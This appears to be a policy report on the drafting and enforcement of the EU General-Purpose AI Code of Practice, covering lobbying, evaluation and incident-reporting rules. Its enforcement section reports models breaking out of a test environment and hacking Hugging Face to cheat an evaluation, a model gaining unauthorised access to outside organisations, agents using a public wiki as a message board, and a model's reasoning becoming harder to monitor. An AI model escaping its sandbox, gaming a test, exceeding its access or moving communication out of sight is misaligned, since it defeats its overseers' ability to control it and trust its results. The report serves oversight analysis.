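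In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by the end of April 2025. They missed that date. In October 2025 they gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. Standards delivered on time would still not have helped providers of general-purpose models, because the request did not cover those models and the providers' duties began in August 2025. The Act therefore called for a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. Its drafters described the code as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard existed.

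### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office's public consultation in the summer of 2024 drew 427 submissions. The office then appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and sought a mix of genders and countries. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

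| Text | Published | Days for comments | Days from the comment deadline to the next text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 | 55 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The drafters received 354 replies to the first draft and had three weeks to read them and write the second. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs warned participants not to treat unchanged passages as settled, since "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". The second draft drew 336 replies. In the last and longest interval, the chairs and the AI Office worked for more than three months without publishing another draft.

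The chairs could change the text without anyone's consent, although they hoped for broad agreement on its structure and principles. The AI Office supplied legal advice and organisation, and in the second draft it also questioned whether the whole list of systemic risks belonged in the code. In a box beside the list, it pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the code, and that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines instead.

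### Who could speak to the drafters

More than 1,000 stakeholders told the AI Office that they wanted to take part, and it approved nearly 400 organisations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports around 1,000 stakeholders in the working groups and provider workshops, including member states' representatives and observers. This may be compatible with the figure of nearly 400 organisations, because an organisation could send several people.

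Each organisation could submit only one feedback form per draft. The form for the first draft of the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked respondents to rate every measure on a four-step scale, from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly as it was. They could explain their ratings in up to 2,000 characters on transparency and copyright, but only 500 (about 80 words) on the systemic-risk measures. Five questions on transparency were only for model providers, including one about which documents would cost them most to produce. Providers are the right people to ask, but the drafters got better information on the costs of those rules than on their benefits.

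The replies were confidential, so nobody can repeat van der Ven's count on them. The best public evidence of who wanted what is the notes the chairs added to the second and third drafts to explain their changes. These mostly refer to "providers" or "stakeholders" and don't name organisations. The final text has no such notes.

Companies that develop models could also talk to the chairs in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that fifteen American companies were invited, nearly half of the total. Other participants attended large online meetings, where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance through a polling tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the office sometimes avoided controversial questions. Campaign groups had long asked for their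 own workshop but got one only after the third draft. According to a participant from the free expression group Article 19, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. That was true by headcount, since just over thirty companies were on the workshop list and several hundred other organisations took part. Voting on questions also favours whichever group has the most people in the meeting. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all.

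The Commission denied favouring anyone. Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes a spokesman who said that all participants could engage "through the same channels". This seems to conflict with the Commission's own announcement of the third draft, which offered dedicated workshops to providers. The announcement also promised extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models, but by then the drafting was in its last round. The chairs disclosed the provider workshops in each draft from December and said that they aimed to be as transparent as possible.

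The campaigners' evidence on who had access is good, but their evidence on what that access achieved is weaker because it relies partly on anonymous insiders. They also found that the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had business ties to model providers. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. This could matter because the thirteen authors had three weeks to read 354 replies. But a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, and nobody has shown that a summary was slanted.

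Some participants quit, including Reporters Without Borders, while others told the campaigners that they stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them. The sharpest complaint about access came from Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), who alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that in the final months the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive sight of the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director, and Oueslati worked for an AI governance nonprofit. Their opinion piece doesn't identify the companies or the changes that resulted.

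### Illegal discrimination as a systemic risk

The code's list of mandatory risks sets much of its scope, because a provider has to analyse each listed risk for each of its most advanced models and decide what level would be unacceptable. The first draft listed six risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the last of these was large-scale discrimination against individuals, communities or societies.

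In December 2024 the chairs shortened the list to five entries and changed this one to "large-scale, illegal discrimination". They gave examples, such as widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions, and excluded lawful expression and deliberate misuse. The new wording was clearer, because courts already decide what counts as illegal discrimination, but weaker, because it left out unfair treatment that no law prohibits. The chairs did not say who had asked for the narrower wording.

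In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed discrimination from the list of risks that providers had to assess. The four that remained were cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Risk to non-discrimination" became one example in a second list. This clearly weakened the obligation, because providers had to assess a risk from the second list only if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

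Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in confidential papers to member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Both companies used identical wording to ask that illegal discrimination be moved to the optional risks. Rights groups wanted the opposite. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights organisation CDT, argues that advanced models will amplify existing risks because so many applications will depend on them. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also wrote to the Commission with concerns.

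The chairs gave a legal reason for narrowing the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, writing that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection law, dealt better with the risks they had removed. The Act does define a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Discrimination fits that phrase poorly, because a simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate as badly as the most advanced model. But as CDT pointed out, the same definition mentions effects on fundamental rights and harm that spreads from a model to the products built on it.

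The law was probably part of the reason, since the AI Office had questioned the list in December, but it can't be the whole reason, because the Act was the same in March as when the chairs put discrimination on the mandatory list. The chairs also applied their reason unevenly, keeping harmful manipulation on the list although the Act already bans certain manipulative techniques. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register that argues the providers' case, asked for manipulation to be removed on that ground. The chairs could answer that a more capable model is likely to be more persuasive but not necessarily more biased. Still, the law allowed either choice, and the companies' request probably influenced the decision.

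The final chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* kept the same four mandatory risks but made the treatment of other risks a little firmer. A provider has to list risks that could be systemic, with fundamental rights among the categories to consider, and analyse them before deciding which ones are. The provider still makes that decision, so a company can leave out discrimination if it thinks the risk isn't specific to its model's advanced capabilities.

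### Outside evaluation of models

The first draft committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder. The testers could include the AI Office and other third parties. The commitment was broad but hard to enforce because "sufficient" could mean almost anything.

According to the chairs, some respondents wanted a stricter rule and others wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary. Providers objected that there were few qualified assessors and feared that the rule would become a system of prior approval. Respondents on all sides asked who would count as qualified.

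The second draft made outside assessment compulsory if a provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why. The draft set criteria for assessors, including technical skill, secure handling of information and independence from the provider. These changes made the duty clearer but weaker, and the chairs said they had added the conditions to address providers' concerns.

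The chairs then tightened the rule in March. Outside assessment became the default for every systemic risk that a provider identified, unless the model was derived from a safe one or was at least as safe as a comparable model already on the market. They also set criteria for showing that a model was at least as safe. For instance, a company whose new model was better than any existing model at finding software flaws could not claim that second exemption, because the new model's scores on relevant tests had to be no higher than the older model's. Under the second draft, the company could have argued from whatever evidence it considered sufficient. A company that found no assessor now had to count the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

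In return, providers would face the duty only from November 2025, could reject assessors who would not protect confidential information, and, after release, could limit outside researchers to access through an online interface. The second draft had asked for "non-restrictive" access. Another paper in the German register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, had said this went far beyond normal practice.

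The rule on testing before release became stronger overall. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft "considerably diluted" compared with the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that tech industry trade bodies called the assessments burdensome. In their paper on the third draft, the providers still wanted outside assessment to be optional, citing a recital in the Act that allows internal or external testing, as appropriate.

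In the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept outside evaluation as the default, with exemptions for models that are similarly safe and for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The German think tank interface had asked for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. The final text includes the first exemption anyway, but it comes close to interface's proposal on the second, raising the suggested length of a public call for evaluators from two weeks to 20 working days. The final rule is also narrower than the third draft, covering outside evaluation of the model rather than risk assessment more generally. An outside evaluator may therefore test what a model can do without judging whether the company has drawn the right conclusions about the danger.

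The Act's wording does little to explain these changes, since it would have allowed a weaker rule. Companies' threats not to sign explain the second draft better than the third. In February 2025 Meta said that it would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation, yet the third draft, published in March, was stricter on this point. The exemptions may have made the stricter rule easier to adopt, because they spare most follow-up models and place the burden mainly on companies releasing something new. The drafters' own views probably also mattered, since several of them work on evaluating or governing advanced models.

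### Reports of serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Respondents liked the first draft's measure on reporting but asked what counted as an incident and how companies should identify and report one. The draft was also inconsistent about near-misses, events that almost became serious incidents. The second draft made the duty clearer but narrower in practice. The chairs listed what a report should contain, made it voluntary to report near-misses, and told signatories to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, a group that did not include breaches of fundamental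 rights. Companies still had to judge what "undue delay" meant.

The third draft was much stronger. It removed the passage on easily identifiable incidents, which several stakeholders had objected to, and set deadlines for a first report.

| What the model led to or was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
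| A serious cybersecurity incident, or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident or, in most of these cases, of its model's involvement. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report also had to mention known near-misses that preceded the incident. The minimum time for keeping records rose from 12 months to 36 because stakeholders had found 12 too short.

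The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the clearest case of comments making the code stricter. The chairs wrote that stakeholders broadly agreed that the reporting duty was important and that its timelines needed clarifying. The chairs could also model the deadlines on Article 73 of the Act, which already sets limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk systems. They added the five-day deadline for cybersecurity themselves. Providers had reason to accept fixed deadlines, since undue delay would be punishable under the Act anyway and a set number of days is easier to plan for.

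In their paper on the third draft, the providers asked for near-misses to be removed, because the Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final text was a compromise. It asks for patterns that a company has detected and can reasonably link to the incident, which may include data on near-misses. Samwald and colleagues kept the four deadlines and again extended the record-keeping period, to five years.

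### Four explanations for the changes

| Provision | First to second draft | Second to third draft | Third draft to final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Clearer, weaker | Weaker | Slightly stronger |
| Outside evaluation | Clearer, weaker | Stronger, with a delayed start | Longer search, narrower task |
| Incident reports | Clearer, narrower | Stronger, clearer | Longer records, softer on near-misses |

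Three provisions are a small sample, and other parts of the code were cut back more. The second draft attached numerical indicators to many duties, such as re-running every evaluation for the highest level of risk every six months. In March the chairs dropped all the indicators, partly because companies could have met the targets without reducing risk, and replaced the six-month cycle with more flexible triggers. They also limited the duty to publish safety frameworks and model reports to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk. The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, although much of the drop came from merging commitments.

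The limits of the Act explain part of this pattern. The code could only help companies comply with duties in the Act, and the chairs cited the Act when they cut back on publication. But parts of the Act were open to interpretation, which left choices to be made. Its wording restrained the chairs less on outside evaluation than on discrimination, and on incident reports it gave them a template for a stricter rule.

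Providers had influence over those choices because they could refuse to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke", so the drafters would concede "enough to get them to sign". If they refused, the Commission could have imposed common rules under Article 56. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to remember this and suggested that the imposed rules could be stricter. But in February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", which gave companies less reason to fear imposed rules.

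Refusal does not seem to have been decisive everywhere, though, because the rule on outside evaluation became stricter a month after Meta's announcement. Companies may have used most of their leverage on copyright. A nonprofit representative told the campaigners that the industry's resistance on evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The second draft had required companies to check for copyright problems in datasets they obtained from others, while the third required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. Providers also won some points by argument alone. The chairs acknowledged that providers in particular had complained about paperwork, and they removed a regular check on whether companies were following their own frameworks. Some of that paperwork may have been useless, in which case removing it reduced safety little.

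Pressure from the US government is harder to connect to particular changes. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that regulation could kill the technology, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over foreign fines on American tech companies. Both came before the third draft and may have strengthened the companies' position. The best-documented intervention is a letter from the US Mission to the EU criticising the code. It became public at the end of April, seven weeks after the chairs had taken discrimination off the mandatory list, so it could have affected only the final text. The changes to these three provisions in that text were small and went in both directions. The Commission had also turned towards deregulation for its own reasons, so changes that Washington wanted might have happened without US pressure.

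The size of the process explains least, since the thousand people around the EU code could not block the text, nor could they protect it, as the rights groups found with discrimination. Size may have had an indirect effect, because the AI Office could not let hundreds of organisations speak. It limited most of them to written forms and popular votes, while a little over thirty companies could talk to the drafters. A process with fifty organisations might have let campaigners talk to the drafters too, but it might also have left out groups such as interface, whose request for a longer search for evaluators matches a change in the final text.

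## How the EU code is enforced

The AI Act would bind model providers even without the code that the thirteen experts delivered in July 2025. The code has no legal force of its own and, as with Global Privacy Control, depends on a statute for enforcement. The code affects how a provider can show that it meets the Act's duties, and therefore what the AI Office has to examine and prove.

### The Act, the code and a signature

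Article 53 of the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. These providers must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of AI training, though the threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers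 of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* allows providers to rely on the voluntary code only until a harmonised standard exists. Providers who follow neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. *Article 55* repeats the rule for models with systemic risk.

The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, had to assess the code before providers could rely on it. On 1 August 2025 they found it adequate, meaning that it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. At that time the Commission could also have approved the code in an implementing act, giving it "general validity" in the EU, a phrase the Act did not define. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July 2026, removed that power on the ground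 that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment and keep monitoring whether the code works.

This closed the most direct route for turning a text with a thousand contributors into a general rule. The Commission can still write common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, but it would first have to reverse its own assessment. Under the Omnibus, signing the code does not create a presumption of compliance, although Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes signing as a way to create one.

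### Who signed

By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms with no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply to them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

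| Company | Documentation and copyright duties (Article 53) | Safety duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Full signatories, such as OpenAI | Can rely on the code | Can rely on the code |
| xAI | Must show another adequate way | Can rely on the code |
| Meta | Must show another adequate way | Must show another adequate way |

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers, the AI Office monitors signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the code. Other companies have to explain their methods, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information because the Office knows less about them. The code therefore affects even companies that rejected it. Meta, for example, can choose its own methods but has to persuade the Office that they are good enough, and the Office will probably judge them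 with the code in mind.

xAI's choice looks sensible for a company that expected its main dispute with the Commission to be over copyright. It can defend its safety work with a text the Commission has already found adequate, and has to construct its own defence only for the duties in Article 53.

### What the safety chapter requires

The final safety and security chapter has ten commitments. Each has a part that an inspector could check from documents and a part that depends on the provider's judgement.

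| Commitment | What an inspector can check | What the provider judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | A written framework exists, and the AI Office received it within five business days of its confirmation | Whether it reflects the state of the art |
| 2. Identifying risks | The provider considered the four mandatory risks | Which other risks are systemic |
| 3. Analysing risks | Tests took place, with outside evaluators or a stated exemption | How hard to test, and which scenarios to model |
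| 4. Accepting risks | The provider set its criteria and risk levels in writing | Where to set the levels, and how large a safety margin to leave |
| 5. Safety measures | The provider described its safeguards | Whether they would withstand misuse |
| 6. Security measures | A stated goal names the attackers the provider must keep out | Whether the protections achieve the goal |
| 7. Model reports | The AI Office has a report by the time of release, or an interim one if it allows a short delay | How much detail and justification is enough |
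| 8. Responsibilities | Named people or bodies hold each of four roles | Whether their resources are appropriate |
| 9. Serious incidents | The first report arrived within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Whether the model was involved |
| 10. Records | The provider kept the documents for ten years | Whether publishing a summary is necessary |

The middle column mostly covers paperwork and timing, which matter because a regulator can't judge a safety decision that nobody wrote down. The performance level depends mainly on the right-hand column. For example, a company has to decide in advance how much help with a biological attack would make a model too dangerous to release, and must not release a model that exceeds this limit. The code does not set the limit. One company could stop at a model that explains published laboratory methods and another at a model that designs new pathogens, and both could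 produce a complete framework on time.

Martino Lena makes a similar criticism, using two examples from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. Because Astra was trained to refuse dangerous requests, a refusal during a capability test doesn't show whether it could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which is the cautious choice because it avoids mistaking a refusal for inability. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it regarded the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that both choices are defensible, but that they are value judgements presented as technical method, and that the code does not require companies to identify them as such. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of where such judgements arise, so that providers would have to explain each one.

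That would make companies easier to compare but would not set a minimum. The Act itself sets a weak minimum, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, not only document them. If a company's limits were absurdly lax, the AI Office could argue that the company had broken the Act even though it had followed the letter of the code.

### Commitment 8 and its checklist

Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company manages systemic risk. The first of its three measures requires a company to allocate four responsibilities. Risk oversight means supervising how the managers handle risk, typically through a committee of the board. Risk ownership belongs to the people who run the work that creates the risk. Support and monitoring belongs to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who helps and challenges the owners and must not also run research or product development. Risk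 assurance is an independent check, for example by an internal auditor, that the rest of the arrangement works.

An inspector could check most of this against an organisation chart. The second measure, which requires "appropriate" people, money, information and computing power for each role, is harder to check. For example, the wording alone does not make clear whether a company with 3,000 employees would breach it by giving its chief risk officer a staff of two. Under the third measure, companies should promote a healthy risk culture, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had failed to.

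The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on the first measure because the need for clarification is greatest there. Although that measure looks concrete, a company could give someone the right title and still leave them out of the decision to release a model. The study interprets the text as a court would, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding provisions and related law, and then their purpose. It also compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for all three and a detailed checklist for the first.

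The checklist makes the commitment more prescriptive without another round of mass consultation, much as ICANN's advisory did for its abuse duty. It came fifteen months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began. A company could dispute it, since the study is not law and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act requires. Similar studies of the vaguer commitments, especially the one on accepting risks, would be more useful but harder to write, because other industries offer fewer precedents.

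### What the AI Office can do

Four articles of the Act contain the Commission's main enforcement powers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, and Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before using Article 93, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Article 101 covers fines.

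The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office, when evaluating a model, demand access to its weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. The Office can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation, and the Commission must check whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. This is a stronger guarantee of independence than FSC's system, in which the company that wants the certificate chooses and pays its auditor.

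In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an infringement must appear likely on first examination.

Fines take longer, and the European Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It also has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with €200 million could be fined up to 7.5 per cent of its turnover. A company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.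 The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model is safe.

The Omnibus gave the Office stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as chatbots. These let it search business premises in the EU, seal records and impose daily penalties until a company complies. They do not extend to the duties on models in Articles 53 and 55, but the largest developers all sell such systems, so the Office will often have both sets of powers over the same company.

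### The same missed step at two companies

Suppose Alder has signed the safety chapter and Birch has signed nothing. Each releases a model that is better at finding software flaws than any already on the market. Neither looks for an outside evaluator or lets one test its model before release. Under the code, outside evaluation is the default, and the exemptions for similarly safe models and for failed searches for an evaluator do not apply here.

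The AI Office can easily find Alder's omission because it already has Alder's model report, which must describe the outside evaluation or justify its absence. The code is not law, so the missing evaluation is not in itself a breach of the law. The Office has to show that Alder's testing fell short of Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Alder can reply that its own staff did this just as well, but that argument is weak because Alder accepted in writing that a model like this one needs outside evaluators. On this point, Alder can no longer rely on the code to show compliance and, like Birch, has to show that it complied in another adequate way.

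Birch never promised outside evaluation, so the Office cannot accuse it of breaking a promise. If Birch sends no explanation of its methods, it has failed to demonstrate compliance and the Office has little left to prove. If Birch sends a 200-page file on its internal testing, the Office has a harder task, because it must explain why those methods are inadequate. It can cite the code as evidence of good practice, but Birch can cite the recital that allows internal testing. The Office's best evidence would be a dangerous ability that its own evaluation found and Birch's tests missed, but that evaluation would take up the time of its few evaluators.

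| What the AI Office must establish | Alder, a signatory | Birch, a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Already in the model report | Needs a request for information |
| What the Act required | Alder's own commitment is strong evidence | The code is evidence, but Birch can dispute it |
| That the company fell short | No exemption applied, and internal tests were not an adequate substitute | Birch's chosen method was not adequate |
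| Fault, if it wants to impose a fine | Alder ignored a rule it had accepted, which suggests at least negligence | Birch should have known that its method was inadequate |

Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets fines, but does not specify whether they raise or lower the fine. Alder would presumably get credit for the commitments it kept and little or none for the one it broke.

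The difference is larger for a duty with a numerical limit. If each company's model were involved in serious damage to property, the Act would require a report "without undue delay", and the code would allow 15 days. If both companies reported the damage 40 days after finding out, Alder would find it very hard to defend that as timely, having agreed to 15. Birch could argue that its investigation was complicated, and the Office would have to persuade a court that 40 days was too long, citing the code and the Act's similar deadline for high-risk systems. The code adds most to enforceability through its reporting deadlines. No court has yet ruled on how much weight a code should carry against a company that signed it, or one that did not.

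### The first four months

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The AI Office's new powers began around the same time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the incident and that 36 people would use the new powers. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was already recruiting. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Omnibus requires that the Office have "adequate resources", but this is subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so the clause does not guarantee any particular sum.

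Mätzler recalls that supervision was very cooperative until the first formal requests in late August. He reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commissioner Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published the required summary of training data. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, after which it risks a fine.

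The first requests did not go to every leading developer, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that, by mid-October, the Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies received formal requests even though they had signed the whole code.

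Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. A clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face hack began in a test. But *Article 55* requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. The exemption would also help OpenAI less if it had already released one of the models, and Stan identifies one as its flagship.

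The reporting duty has also had an early test. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen notes that the timing matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. This use of the wiki may not count as a serious incident under the Act, in which case the code's deadlines would not have applied. Still, the deadlines are the easiest part of the code to check, and outsiders cannot check them unless the Commission publishes the dates.

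Critics have mostly complained that the Office is too passive. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports his criticism. Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena. The Commission has also sounded tougher. On 11 September Regnier told reporters it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

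People outside the Office can prompt it to act through the whistleblower tool, the channel for companies that build on a model, or a public complaint tool. Anyone can use the public tool for matters that fall exclusively to the Office, as 高 explains. Only companies that build on a model have a right to give their views before the Commission closes a case that their complaint started, so a campaign group that spent nine months commenting on the code has no such right, even if it spots the breach first.

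Because enforcement is central, the model rules have at least avoided a delay that has affected other parts of the Act. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be their single point of contact. The AI Office does not need those authorities to supervise models.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered a company to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a procedure that involves requests, preliminary findings, a hearing and a decision, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of reluctance. The Commission could have used its emergency power much sooner than it could complete that procedure, but it first needed an initial finding that a provider had probably broken the Act, and the experts were still arguing about whether the Act applied.

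## Rules drafted by few parties: the Bangladesh Accord, the Seoul commitments and California's law

If having many participants weakens a rule, we would expect small groups to write stricter and more enforceable rules than the EU code. Three small processes had very different results. In 2013, unions and clothing brands negotiated an enforceable contract on factory safety in Bangladesh. Sixteen AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but nobody can enforce them. California passed a law on advanced AI in 2025, after 23 researchers wrote a report for the governor. The state can enforce the law, but developers write most of the rules it enforces.

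### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. Within weeks, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Its first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

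Much of the drafting happened before the disaster, as labour groups had been negotiating a similar memorandum with brands since 2011. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, recalls that Gap contributed to the text but announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its factories itself. Only two brands, PVH and Tchibo, had signed when the building collapsed. Many of the same organisations negotiated both agreements, so the number of drafters can't explain why the memorandum failed and the Accord succeeded. The collapse had made it much more embarrassing for a brand to refuse to sign.

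The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) sorts each brand's suppliers into tiers. Roughly 30% or more of the garments a brand buys from Bangladesh each year must come from factories that get inspections, repairs and fire safety training. At least 65% must come from factories that get inspections and repairs, with or without the training. The other suppliers get a limited inspection for serious hazards.

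An independent safety inspector reports on each factory within two weeks of a visit and publishes the findings within six weeks. Brands must require the factory to carry out repairs on a fixed timetable and to keep paying its workers for up to six months if it closes for the work. They must stop buying from any supplier that refuses to take part. The brands pay for the programme in proportion to how much they buy, up to $500,000 a year each. An outsider could check most of these duties, but brands must also negotiate terms that make repairs "financially feasible" for the factory, and the Accord doesn't define that phrase.

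### Binding arbitration

If a union thinks a brand has broken the Accord, it can petition a steering committee with three union seats, three company seats and a neutral chair from the ILO. The committee has 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side can then appeal to an arbitrator, whose decision is final and enforceable in the courts of the brand's home country. Because the unions are parties to the contract, those with the most reason to notice a breach can also act on it.

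The arbitration clause specified no governing law, legal seat or procedural rules (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2013). If a brand refused to arbitrate, the unions would have no obvious court to ask for an order.

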